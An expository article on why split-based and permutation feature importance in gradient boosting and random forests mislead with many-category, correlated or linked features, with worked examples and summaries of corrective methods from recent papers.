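Even without a search, chance produces a positive gain, just as it produces a drop in impurity. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for squared error, an arbitrary split on a useless feature gains σ²/2 on average, where σ² is the variance of g. In their example this is 0.5, regardless of the number of rows. The gain from a real effect grows with the number of rows. X1's effect adds about ½ × 0.0025 per row to the gain of the first split, so it takes 400 rows to add 0.5. Searching the groupings of X2 more than triples the chance gain, so X1 needs roughly a thousand rows to match X2's gain at the first split.

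### Later trees keep fitting the noise

With a shrinkage of 0.1, the first tree in the twelve-row example moves the predictions only a tenth of the way. The second tree then splits off the category with two 0s, for a gain of 0.29, which is again more than the yes/no feature offers. After two trees, the useless feature has a split importance of 0.59, and the useful yes/no feature has none.

The gain from a real effect shrinks as trees are added. If each tree removes a tenth of what remains of X1's effect, each gain is 81% of the one before, and all the gains together add up to only about 5.3 times the first. The gain from any single chance pattern shrinks in the same way, but a column with many values contains many such patterns, and new ones appear in the smaller groups further down each tree. Training can continue until the trees have fitted individual rows, so a longer run tends to give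 the useless features a larger share of the total gain.

### Scoring splits on separate rows

Zhang and colleagues propose two fixes. One, which they call unbiased gain, is a new importance score computed for an existing model using held-out rows.

1. Send the held-out rows down each tree and note which group they reach at every split.
2. For the group before the split and for each of the two new groups, take G from the training rows.
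3. Draw the same number of held-out rows from each of these three groups, and calculate G′/H′ from them, where G′ and H′ are the sums of g and h over those rows.
4. Put the products into the gain formula in place of the squares.

½ × [G_L × G′_L/H′_L + G_R × G′_R/H′_R − G × G′/H′]

A square is positive whatever the sign of the noise, whereas the product of a training number and an independent held-out number is as likely to be negative as positive when the feature is useless. In the twelve-row example, the category split's score falls from 0.30 to zero if the held-out rows have equal numbers of 1s and 0s on each side of the split. If the other side stays even, the score is 0.25 when the split-off category again has only 1s and −0.25 when it has only 0s. The yes/no feature keeps its score of 0.17 if its shares are the same in the held-out rows.

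Putting held-out rows straight into the ordinary formula would not work, because the formula would square their numbers too. The equal draws in step 3 matter because the average of a ratio such as G′/H′ can depend on how many rows go into it. On the artificial table, unbiased gain ranked X1 first and gave X2 and X3 an average of zero.

The other repair, UnbiasedGBM, changes how the trees grow. At each split the algorithm divides the rows at random into three equal parts.

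1. On the first part, find the best split for each feature.
2. On the second part, score those splits and choose the feature with the highest score.
3. On the third part, calculate the unbiased gain of the chosen split, and stop splitting the group if it isn't positive.

In step 2, a feature with 31 possible groupings has one candidate split, like a yes/no feature, and the two splits are compared on rows that weren't used to find either of them.

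Dividing the rows leaves less data for each step, but Zhang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy across 60 classification data sets. They ranked four tuned methods on each data set by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. UnbiasedGBM had an average rank of 1.72, ahead of CatBoost (2.43), LightGBM (2.85) and XGBoost (3.00). It also did better on tables with only numerical features. Using the same rows for steps 2 and 3 improved the results further. The comparison left out tables on which LightGBM's default settings already reached an AUC above 0.95.

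One of the 60 data sets, on how chemicals build up in living things, has 779 rows and a feature with 224 categories, or about three and a half rows per category. Leaving out this feature raised LightGBM's AUC from 0.779 to 0.787, but raised UnbiasedGBM's only from 0.809 to 0.811.

The evidence that unbiased gain is better for selecting features is weaker. On 14 data sets, Zhang and colleagues kept the top 10%, 20% or 30% of features by each score and retrained a boosted model on them. Unbiased gain had an average rank of 1.43, against 2.71 for both ordinary split importance and permutation importance and 3.14 for SHAP. But they computed the scores on the training set, where shuffling a memorised column raises the error. The test therefore does not show whether unbiased gain beats permutation importance on held-out rows.

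### Cross-validated choice of the splitting feature

Adler and Painsky (2022) present cross-validated boosting in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*. At each split, the method rotates the rows so that all of them stay in use.

1. Divide the group's rows at random into five parts.
2. For each feature, find the best split on four parts and measure its error on the fifth. Repeat until every part has served as the test, and average the errors.
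3. Choose the feature with the lowest average error, and stop if even that error is worse than not splitting.
4. Find the best split on the chosen feature using all the rows in the group.

The experiments used tables of 6,000 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. Every model had 100 trees of depth 3, and each experiment ran 100 times. When the outcome was a random coin flip, the features with 50 and 100 categories together received almost 90% of the split importance in LightGBM and in a standard version of Friedman's method. The bias was milder in CatBoost. Cross-validated boosting gave every feature zero importance because its trees made no splits.

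They then made the 10-category feature informative by setting the probability that the outcome was 1 to 0.7 in five of its categories and 0.3 in the other five. The table shows this feature's share of the total importance, which should be 100%.

| Method | Split importance | SHAP | Permutation importance on held-out rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's method | 37% | not reported | 95.4% |
| LightGBM | 42% | 55.3% | 95.4% |
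| CatBoost (its own default score in the first column) | 91% | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| Cross-validated boosting | 99.5% | not reported | 99.9% |

This signal is far stronger than the one in Zhang and colleagues' example, and the dataset has 6,000 rows. Even so, more than half of LightGBM's total split importance went to features that have no effect.

Adler and Painsky also used real data from an Amazon competition to predict whether an employee should get access to a resource. The resource's ID has 7,518 categories in 32,769 rows. Friedman's method, LightGBM and CatBoost all gave the ID high importance, yet Friedman's method and LightGBM predicted better without it. Cross-validated boosting gave the ID almost no importance and had about the same error with or without it.

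On ten real data sets, with the same fixed settings for all methods, cross-validated boosting had the lowest error on only one and beat LightGBM on four. Its error was about 16% higher than the best method's on two sets of house prices and within 1% of it on several others. Adler and Painsky call this competitive, which is fair for unoptimised code, but these results don't show the accuracy gain that Zhang and colleagues report. The standard version of Friedman's method did far worse on data on online ad clicks, where one feature has 25,573 categories in 30,000 rows. Half of the sampled rows were clicks, and predicting 50% for every row would have given a log loss of 0.693, but the method's log loss was 0.915.

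### How the libraries treat categories

XGBoost users have to switch on its support for categories. According to XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, it then either separates one category from all the others or sorts the categories and looks for the best cut-off. LightGBM's *Features* describes the same kind of sorting, by each category's G/H. Sorting lets the library find the best of all 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to split k categories into two groups by checking only k − 1 cut-offs.

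Sorting the categories by their share of 1s saves time but doesn't reduce the bias. The search still finds the grouping that best separates the 1s from the 0s, even when the feature is useless and the separation is due to chance.

CatBoost turns each category into a number. CatBoost's *Transforming categorical features to numerical features* gives the formula for a yes/no outcome, which it applies after shuffling the rows:

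(earlier rows in this category with outcome 1 + prior) / (earlier rows in this category + 1)

In CatBoost's example, the categories are musical genres and the prior is 0.05. The first rock song is coded as 0.05. Its outcome is 0, so the second rock song is coded as 0.05/2 = 0.025. The second song's outcome is 1, so the third is coded as 1.05/3 = 0.35. The calculation never uses a row's own outcome. If every row has its own category, as with an ID number, every row is coded as 0.05 and the trees can't split on the feature. This may partly explain why CatBoost's bias was milder in the simulations. By default, in ordinary use, CatBoost codes features with only two values directly instead, as its *Categorical features* page explains.

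The libraries also differ in the score they report by default, so two analysts who ask for "feature importance" may get different quantities.

| Library | Default importance score |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, `get_score` | Number of splits on the feature |
| XGBoost, scikit-learn interface | Average gain per split |
| LightGBM, scikit-learn interface | Number of splits on the feature |
| CatBoost, most models | Average change in the prediction when the feature changes, scaled to add up to 100 |
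| CatBoost, ranking models | Change in the loss when the feature is removed from the trees |

The entry for `get_score` comes from XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for version 0.80, and the entry for the scikit-learn interface comes from MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*. The LightGBM entry comes from its documentation for version 3.3.5. Defaults can change between releases, so it's safer to name the score in the code.

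The choice of importance measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model splits 50 times on a useless feature, with a gain of 0.3 each time, and once on a useful feature, with a gain of 5. The useless feature ranks higher by number of splits (50 to 1) and total gain (15 to 5), but lower by average gain (0.3 to 5). Average gain can also mislead, because one lucky split can put a feature first.

CatBoost's *Feature importance* gives the formula for its usual score. For each split, it takes the squared distance of each side's value from their average, multiplies it by the number of rows on that side, and adds the two results. These sums are never negative, and the final scores always add up to 100 across all features, so, like split importance in a fully grown tree, they can't show that none of the features matter.

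CatBoost's importance score for ranking models compares the loss with and without the feature, so it can be negative. But if the analyst supplies both training and validation data, CatBoost calculates the score on the training data, where memorised noise still lowers the loss.

### What held-out permutation importance can and cannot fix

Permutation importance on held-out rows avoids most of this bias. In Adler and Painsky's simulations, the useless features scored about zero on average, but individual scores varied more for features with more categories, as they did in Strobl and colleagues' forests.

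However, permutation importance is calculated on a model that has already learned the noise. Suppose the model for the twelve-row example is a single tree with one split and no shrinkage. It predicts 1.0 for the category that had two 1s and 0.4 for all the others. On new rows, where the categories are still unrelated to the outcome, its average squared error is 0.30. Predicting 0.5 for every row would give 0.25, so the split has made the predictions worse. Shuffling the categories among the new rows leaves the expected error at 0.30, because it replaces one meaningless assignment with another. The expected permutation importance is therefore zero. This is correct for a feature unrelated to the outcome, but it does not show that the model would be better without the feature.

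The yes/no feature also has a permutation importance of zero, because the tree never splits on it. But if its shares hold in new data, a tree trained on that feature alone would have an error of 0.22. Shuffling columns in the existing model can't distinguish the harmful feature from the neglected one. That requires retraining without the six-category feature and comparing errors on held-out rows, as Adler and Painsky did with the resource ID.

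## When accurate models disagree about which features matter

A model can predict very well and still have a permutation importance close to zero for every feature. This happens when several features are substitutes, meaning that they carry the same information, so the model can lose any one of them and still get that information from the others. Altmann's *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* gives the example of predicting heart attacks from a person's weight today and their weight yesterday.

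### Thirty measurements of the same cells

The Wisconsin breast cancer data has 569 tumour samples, each labelled malignant or benign. Its 30 features come from digitised images of cells that doctors drew out with a fine needle. They give the mean, standard error and "worst" value (the average of the three largest) for each of ten properties of the cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter, area and texture. A nucleus with a large radius also has a large perimeter and area. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, counted 21 pairs of features with a correlation stronger than 0.9.

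In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies 97% of held-out samples correctly. But shuffling any one feature in the training data lowers training accuracy by at most 0.012, or about five of the 426 samples. On the 143 held-out samples, the changes in accuracy look like chance. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that no feature matters.

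Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, got the same result with a forest that was about 95% accurate. They also computed drop-column importance, the loss of accuracy after removing a feature and retraining, and no feature looked important by that score either.

Measuring importance by the change in accuracy makes the problem worse. A forest classifies a sample as malignant if the average probability from its trees is above one half. If shuffling the radius column lowers that average from 0.95 to 0.85, the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

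The scikit-learn developers remove the substitutes. They compute the rank correlation between every pair of features, group similar features by hierarchical clustering with a cut-off chosen by eye, and keep one feature from each group. A new forest trained on the remaining features is still 97% accurate, and its permutation scores are easier to interpret because most of the close substitutes are gone. But the code keeps whichever column of a group comes first in the table, so that column's score describes the whole group. If the code kept perimeter instead of radius, perimeter would be credited with the group's importance.

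Parr and colleagues look for replaceable features by training a forest to predict each feature from the other 29. This can also detect when several features jointly determine another, which correlations between pairs may miss. The forests explained 99.5% of the variance in mean radius and 99.4% in mean perimeter, but only 43.4% in the standard error of symmetry. Dropping nine of the most replaceable features had little effect on accuracy.

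### The arithmetic of a copied feature

Suppose the outcome y equals a feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and the table also contains an exact copy of x. One model predicts y from x alone and makes no errors. After shuffling, each row has a value x′ from a random row, and the average squared error is

E[(x − x′)²] = 1 + 1 = 2

So x has a permutation importance of 2 and its copy has 0. Another model predicts half of x plus half of the copy, which also makes no errors. Shuffling x now changes only half of the prediction, and the average squared error is

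E[(x − ½x′ − ½x)²] = ¼ × 2 = 0.5

The copy also scores 0.5. In general, a column with weight w scores 2w² as long as the weights add up to 1.

| Model (all make no errors) | Shuffle x | Shuffle the copy | Shuffle both in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 x + 0.1 copy | 1.62 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.5 x + 0.5 copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 x − 2 copy | 18 | 8 | 2 |

Testing accuracy cannot distinguish these models, and their individual scores range from 0 to 18. With ten identical columns of equal weight, each column would score only 0.02, although together they determine the outcome completely. The Wisconsin forest has a similar problem, but its columns form groups of near-copies rather than exact copies.

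SHAP values also depend on which of these models the analyst has. If x follows a normal distribution, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80 in the model that uses only x. In the model that uses x and its copy equally, each gets 0.40. Unlike the permutation scores, these two values still add up to 0.80.

Drop-column importance is zero for both columns, because a retrained model can always use the other one. When Parr and colleagues duplicated the longitude column in a table of New York apartment rents, the drop-column importance of longitude, previously the strongest feature, disappeared. Near-copies can have almost the same effect. In a simulation by Altmann, the outcome was the sum of four equally important features plus noise. When two of them had a correlation of 0.99, a random forest lost almost nothing by doing without either one. (Their permutation scores rose instead, partly because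 shuffling one of two linked features creates unrealistic rows.)

### Forests share credit, boosting may concentrate it

When two columns are identical, a forest uses each about half the time. It also spreads credit among near-copies, because each split considers only a random subset of features. In the Wisconsin forest, each split considers about five of the 30 features, so perimeter is often available when radius and area are not.

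Parr and colleagues saw this in the rent data, where longitude and its duplicate had roughly equal permutation and split importance. The sharing weakened quickly when they added random noise to the duplicate. Noise of up to 0.0005 degrees, about 40 metres in New York, still lowered the importance of the real column, but with noise of up to 0.001 degrees, the real column kept most of its importance.

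Boosting libraries normally consider every feature at every split. If one of two similar features is slightly more informative, perhaps because its measurements are less noisy, the model can choose it repeatedly. If the features are identical, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, and a program that always takes the earlier column gives that column all the importance. XGBoost's developers also expect boosting to put all the importance on one of two identical features, though they add that it is not always so simple in practice.

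Caraker and colleagues propose another cause, which they call first-mover bias. They hypothesise that the feature a boosted model chooses first keeps a small advantage in the residuals, and that this advantage grows over thousands of trees. They tested this on artificial data with groups of five correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, a single XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees gave less consistent SHAP rankings than any other method they tried.

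The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. The large model predicted worse than the best of 30 smaller XGBoost models, and its rankings were less consistent than theirs even when the features were uncorrelated. The proposed advantage also fails in a simple linear case. Suppose y is the average of features A and B, which have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each has a covariance of 0.95 with y. After the model fits a tenth of A's effect, the covariance with the residuals is 0.855 for A and 0.865 for B, so B is now the better choice.

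Whatever the cause, the rankings change. Caraker and colleagues trained on the same rows of the Wisconsin data 50 times, using a new random seed each time. They computed the average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| Best of 200 XGBoost models | 0.339 |
| Best of 30 XGBoost models | 0.376 |
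| Average of XGBoost models with different seeds | 0.862 |
| Random forest | 0.922 |
| Average of XGBoost models with varied settings | 0.925 |

Trying more settings did not help, because the search could select a different model each time. On California house prices, with only eight features and weaker correlations, the best of 30 XGBoost models already had an agreement of 0.969.

Consistent rankings are not necessarily correct. A forest that spreads credit evenly over ten near-copies of a feature will do so every time, even if only one of them affects the outcome. Caraker and colleagues defined the true importance in their simulations as equal within each group, so methods that spread credit evenly were bound to look accurate.

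### Shuffling groups together

The last column of the copied-feature table is 2 for every model. Shuffling x and its copy in the same order replaces both with the same value x′, so the prediction is x′ whatever the weights. This method, called grouped permutation importance, measures how much the model relies on the information in the group, without dividing the importance among the group's features.

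The columns must move together, in the same random order. If each column gets its own order, the model that uses half of each scores 1.5 and the model that uses only x still scores 2, so the models disagree again. Moving the columns together also preserves the relationships within the group, so radius still matches perimeter and area in every shuffled row, but it breaks the relationships with features outside the group.

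Parr and colleagues recommend shuffling collinear features together, and their software accepts lists of features as groups. In the rent data, latitude and longitude scored very high as a pair, which makes sense because together they give the location. Groups may overlap, so the scores need not add up to a meaningful total.

The analyst chooses the groups, and the choice affects the ranking. A group of ten columns may outrank a single column because it contains more information. Grouping also can't show which member of a group matters. On the Wisconsin data, it could show that the forest relies on nucleus size, but not whether radius or area measures it better.

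### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The four models in the copied-feature table all make the same predictions on ordinary rows. More often, good models make slightly different predictions and have nearly the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a chosen kind whose loss is close to the lowest possible:

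Rashomon set = all models f in the class with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

The analyst chooses the class, such as all trees with at most four levels of splits, and the tolerance ε. Some researchers define the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest loss instead.

*All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) defines model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in the Rashomon set. A model's reliance on a feature is its permutation importance, expressed mainly as the ratio of the model's error after permuting the feature to its error before, rather than as the difference between them.

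If a feature's lowest importance among the good models in the class is well above zero on the difference scale, all of those models rely on it. If its highest importance is close to zero, none of them do. A wide range means that some good models rely on the feature heavily and others hardly use it, which is typical of features that can substitute for each other.

In the copied-feature example, a model that adds x and its copy with non-negative weights has an average squared error of at most 0.01 when the two weights add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. Across these models, the importance of x ranges from about 0 to 2.2, because a model can use the copy instead. The importance of the pair ranges only from 1.8 to 2.2, because every one of these models must use at least one of the two features.

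A narrow range of importance applies only to the chosen model class and tolerance. A feature that every good shallow tree uses may be unnecessary in a boosted model. The range is also hard to compute, because the Rashomon set can be enormous. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that a table with only ten yes/no features can have more than a trillion near-optimal trees of depth four.

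### One sparse tree against 10,000

Arslan and colleagues wrote a program that lists decision trees in order, starting with the best. A tree's loss is the share of rows it misclassifies plus a small penalty for each leaf, which favours trees with few leaves. To measure a feature's importance, they remove it and calculate how much the losses of the best trees rise. In COMPAS, a well-known data set on reoffending, removing the feature "more than three prior offences" raised the losses noticeably.

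The study tested how many trees this measure needs, using 29 classification data sets and resampling each one 20 times. It compared the scores from the single best tree and from the best 100 trees with reference scores from the best 10,000.

| Agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features nearly the same (Jaccard index of at least 0.8) | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
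| Whole ranking similar (Kendall's τ of at least 0.7) | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The Jaccard index is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five that share four features have an index of only 0.67, so the threshold of 0.8 is strict. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of features in two rankings, and a value of 0.7 means that about 85% of the pairs are in the same order in both.

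The best tree usually identified the same few leading features as the set of 10,000 trees but rarely ranked the rest in the same order. The ranking from the 10,000 trees is more stable, but it is not known to be correct, and the experiment covered only small trees with yes/no features, not forests or boosting. The score is a form of drop-column importance, so an exact copy of a feature has zero importance in the best-tree version because the best loss is the same without it.

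### Twenty-one models of one experiment

Model families can disagree even when no column in the table is an obvious copy of another. Electrospinning uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) used 96 experiments in which researchers had set four inputs and measured the average fibre diameter. They trained 21 models, including linear models, forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP value.

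| Input | Standard deviation of the rank | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the solution | 0 | 1.0 |
| Distance to the collector | 0.53 | 3.1 |
| Flow rate | 0.92 | 2.9 |
| Voltage | 0.93 | 3.0 |

All 21 models ranked concentration first, which fits the physics, since concentration determines how thick the solution is and how well it resists stretching. The models did not agree on the order of the other three inputs. If each model had ranked those three at random, the average rank correlation between two models would have been 0.6, and Mahdian and colleagues found 0.584. Almost all the overall agreement therefore comes from concentration ranking first, although the tree-based models did agree more with each other than with other families.

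Of the 21 models, the tree ensembles explained nearly 90% of the variance, the linear models did moderately well and the neural networks were erratic, so some of the disagreement comes from poor models. The study shows that a conclusion about flow rate can depend on the choice of model, but not how much equally good models would differ. The data, with only 96 rows and one dominant input, may also contain too little information to rank the weaker inputs.

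### Averaging models before computing importance

An analyst with several good models can either average their importance scores or average their predictions and compute the importance scores of the combined model. The two methods generally give different results because loss is not a linear function of the predictions. In the copied-feature example, suppose one model uses only x and another uses only the copy. Averaging their permutation scores gives each column (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Averaging their predictions gives the half-and-half model, in which each column scores 0.5.

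Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for averaging the predictions first. Their argument is strongest for drop-column importance, which compares a model trained with the feature and one trained without it. Each model has some excess loss, meaning loss above that of the best possible predictor, and the error in the importance score is roughly

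excess loss without the feature − excess loss with the feature + sampling noise

Averaging the scores of many models reduces random variation but leaves this difference in place. Averaging the predictions makes the models themselves better, so both excess losses fall. For squared error and B models whose predictions have correlation ρ, the systematic part of the error is multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

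Averaging trees reduces the variance of a forest by this factor. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error is 55% of the error from averaging the scores.

Simulations in which the true importance was known confirmed the advantage for forests and neural networks. The advantage also held for SAGE, a score that uses the Shapley value to divide a model's reduction in loss among the features. For ordinary permutation importance, the gain was barely visible, even though the combined models predicted much better. Permutation importance subtracts a model's loss on the original rows from the same model's loss on the shuffled rows, so most of the excess loss cancels out.

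Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over separately trained models before taking absolute values. This amounts to explaining the averaged model, although it appears to be the opposite recommendation. SHAP values are linear in the model, so with the same reference data, the SHAP values of an averaged model equal the average of the individual models' SHAP values. Their warning concerns a single long boosted model, which is a sum of dependent trees and not an average of independent models.

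Averaging models before scoring their features can also change conclusions on real data. Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual associations and trained ten LightGBM models. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, against 54% for a typical single model. Two proteins related to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out in the averaged model's drop-column scores. When the ten models were scored separately and the scores averaged, the results for those two proteins were hard to distinguish from zero.

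These proteins are biologically plausible, but nobody knows their true importance for the prediction. Paillard and colleagues also tested breast cancer data on 50 genes from 572 patients. They shuffled the values of 40 genes among the patients, so only the other ten, all known cancer genes, could be informative. Averaging the models placed more of those ten near the top of the ranking than averaging the scores did. The test used neural networks and logistic regressions, not tree ensembles.

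## When shuffling one of two linked features creates impossible data

Another problem with permutation importance is that shuffling only one of several related features can create rows that describe impossible cases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

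Some features are exact functions of others. Astronomers who detect gamma rays with ground-based telescopes describe the image of each event by its brightness (SIZE), its WIDTH and LENGTH, and a density calculated from all three:

DENS = log₁₀(SIZE / (WIDTH × LENGTH))

Shuffling WIDTH leaves the old densities in place, so nearly every row violates the formula. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns that this can make permutation scores misleading.

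A trained model still returns predictions for the impossible rows that shuffling creates. This is extrapolation, meaning prediction for combinations of feature values unlike any in the training data. The errors it causes become part of the shuffled feature's importance score.

### A simulation with two linked features

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated a simulation that Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou designed to show the effect. It has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

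y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x1 and x2 are related. The simulation draws two correlated numbers from a normal distribution and converts each to a value between 0 and 1, an arrangement known as a Gaussian copula. The researcher can set the correlation anywhere from 0 upwards.

Suppose a linear model has learned the equation exactly. As in the copied-feature example, a feature with weight β then has a permutation importance of 2β² times its variance. The variance here is 1/12, so the importance is β²/6, which is 0.1667 for x1 and 0.375 for x10. The importance of x1 is the same whether its correlation with x2 is 0 or 0.9, because the formula doesn't include the correlation.

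The conditional score replaces x1 with a value drawn from cases that have the same x2. It equals 2β² times the variance that x1 still has once x2 is known. With no correlation this is again 0.1667. At a correlation of 0.9, x2 nearly determines x1 and only about a fifth of the variance remains. Borgonovo and colleagues put the true conditional score at 0.0332. (Their true scores for the unlinked features are about 5% higher at 0.9 than at 0. The formula gives no change, so this probably comes from how they estimated them.)

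### How trees predict for rows outside the data

When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the training rows lie in a narrow band around x1 = x2. The two values differ by more than 0.5 in only one or two of 2,000 rows. Shuffling x1 raises that number to about 500.

If x1 and x2 are both 0.1 in a row and shuffling changes x1 to 0.9, the pair's contribution to y in the equation rises from 0.2 to 1.0. A tree cannot calculate this increase, because it can only return the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf, and almost no training row has a high x1 and a low x2. A tree that splits only on x1 sends the row to a leaf where both features are near 0.9, while a tree that splits only on x2 sends it to a leaf where both are near 0.1.

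| Model | Pair's contribution after the shuffle | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Tree that splits on x1 only | 1.8 | 2.56 |
| Tree that splits on x2 only | 0.2 | 0 |

Breiman's original method measures the rise in error for each tree separately, then averages the results. The average for these two trees is 1.28, twice the 0.64 for the correct equation. Software that averages the trees' predictions first would predict 1.0 for this row, giving a squared change of 0.64, the same as the equation. Real trees split on both features in varying proportions, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example.

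Forests also favour linked features while the trees are growing. The training algorithm scores each candidate split by how well the feature separates the outcomes at that point, without holding the other features fixed. Because x2 rises with x1, x1 on its own appears to have a weight of about 1.9, more than the 1.5 of x10. Trees therefore split on x1 or x2 early and often, and either split captures part of the effect of both. This leaves fewer splits for the other features, so the forest models their effects less closely and shuffling them harms its predictions less.

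*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) reports a simulation with twelve features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The others were independent, with weights of −5, −5 and −2 for x5 to x7 and 0 for the rest. When several features competed for the first split, trees chose x4, which has no effect, more often than x5 or x6, which have weights of −5. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) explains this result by calculating each feature's correlation with the outcome. It is 0.78 for x4, because x4 is correlated with x1, x2 and x3, but only −0.36 for x5.

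### The 2026 replication

For each correlation setting, Borgonovo and colleagues generated 2,000 rows, trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, and tested them on 2,000 new rows. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the scores.

With no correlation, the permutation scores of all three models matched the true values. At a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 scored about the same as before in the linear model and the neural network, but higher in the forest. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou had also found that the linked pair's importance in flexible models increases as the correlation rises.

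The linear model and the neural network had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they had essentially recovered the equation. Extrapolation did not hurt them because the same equation holds everywhere. The forest had an error of 0.12 and explained 85% of the variance. The linear model is safe in this test only because the true relationship is linear.

Restricting the shuffle so that x1 and x2 kept their relationship lowered the scores of the linear model and the neural network to about 0.0332. The forest's scores also fell but varied more.

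### House prices

The models' roles are reversed on the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. The outcome is the typical value of owner-occupied homes in thousands of dollars, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84.3. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a forest, a neural network and a linear model with 78 added terms, one for the product of each pair of features. On the test rows, the linear model explained 92% of the variance, the network 85% and the forest 80%.

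In the linear model, ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, ranked first with a permutation importance of about 220. Predicting the average price everywhere would give a squared error of only about 84, so the shuffled predictions were much worse than having no model. When the researchers restricted the shuffle, ZN's score fell to 0.72 and the crime rate's fell from about 95 to 0.65. Access to highways and the property tax rate became the most important features.

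The common way of computing SHAP values has the same problem because it also combines one row's values with those of other rows. For a home worth 8.8, which the linear model valued at 6.0, the tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate it was about −1,000.

The forest's scores changed little when the researchers restricted the shuffle. One reason is that a forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of prices in the data, while the product of two mismatched features has no such limit. The effect on the neural network was in between. It ranked highway access and the tax rate highest either way, but its score for highway access was about four times as high without the restriction.

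The linear model had the best accuracy on held-out rows, which is the usual test. But those rows contain the same links between features as the training rows, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the model predicts for impossible combinations of feature values.

### Shuffling among similar rows

Several methods avoid extrapolation by giving a feature only values that fit the rest of the row. The conditional permutation importance of Strobl and colleagues does this using cut-offs already in the trees, and it differs from Breiman's method only in how it shuffles.

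1. Choose the features to hold fixed, for example all those whose correlation with the feature of interest is at least 0.2.
2. Collect every cut-off that a tree uses for them, and divide all the rows at each cut-off. This produces a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest only among the rows within each cell.

A tree's cut-offs on x2 divide the rows into cells, and x1 is shuffled only within each cell. If the tree cuts x2 at 0.3 and 0.6, a row with x2 = 0.1 can receive x1 only from rows where x2 is at most 0.3. At a correlation of 0.9, nearly all of those x1 values are below 0.5. Dividing the rows this way doesn't remove the link completely, because x1 and x2 still rise together inside each cell, and a tree with few cut-offs produces wide cells.

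Strobl and colleagues tried the method on 310 short protein fragments, predicting whether each one binds to a target molecule. The 104 features were 13 chemical properties at each of eight positions. The leading features stayed at the top under both kinds of shuffle. Below them, polarity at position 3 rose from 11th to 7th, and two features of position 8 that are correlated with influential ones swapped 8th and 9th place. These changes are small, and the true order is unknown.

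On the housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues predicted the feature from the other features and shuffled only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values.

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others on this scale.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual value to get a residual for every row, and shuffle the residuals among the rows.
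4. Add each shuffled residual to the row's prediction.
5. Convert the result back to the original scale by rank.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and a row has x2 = 0.9. On the normal scale x2 is 1.28, so the prediction for x1 is 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15. If the row receives a residual of −0.5, the new value is 0.65, which converts back to x1 = 0.74. The row still has a high x1 and a high x2. Without the conversions to and from the normal scale (steps 1 and 5), the prediction would be about 0.86, and a residual of +0.2 would produce an x1 above 1, which never occurs. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) also shuffles only the part of a feature that the others can't explain, and adds a significance test based on the mean score divided by its standard error.

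Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original ones if a Gaussian copula describes the links between the features. The ten-feature simulation was designed to meet this condition, but in real data it is an assumption.

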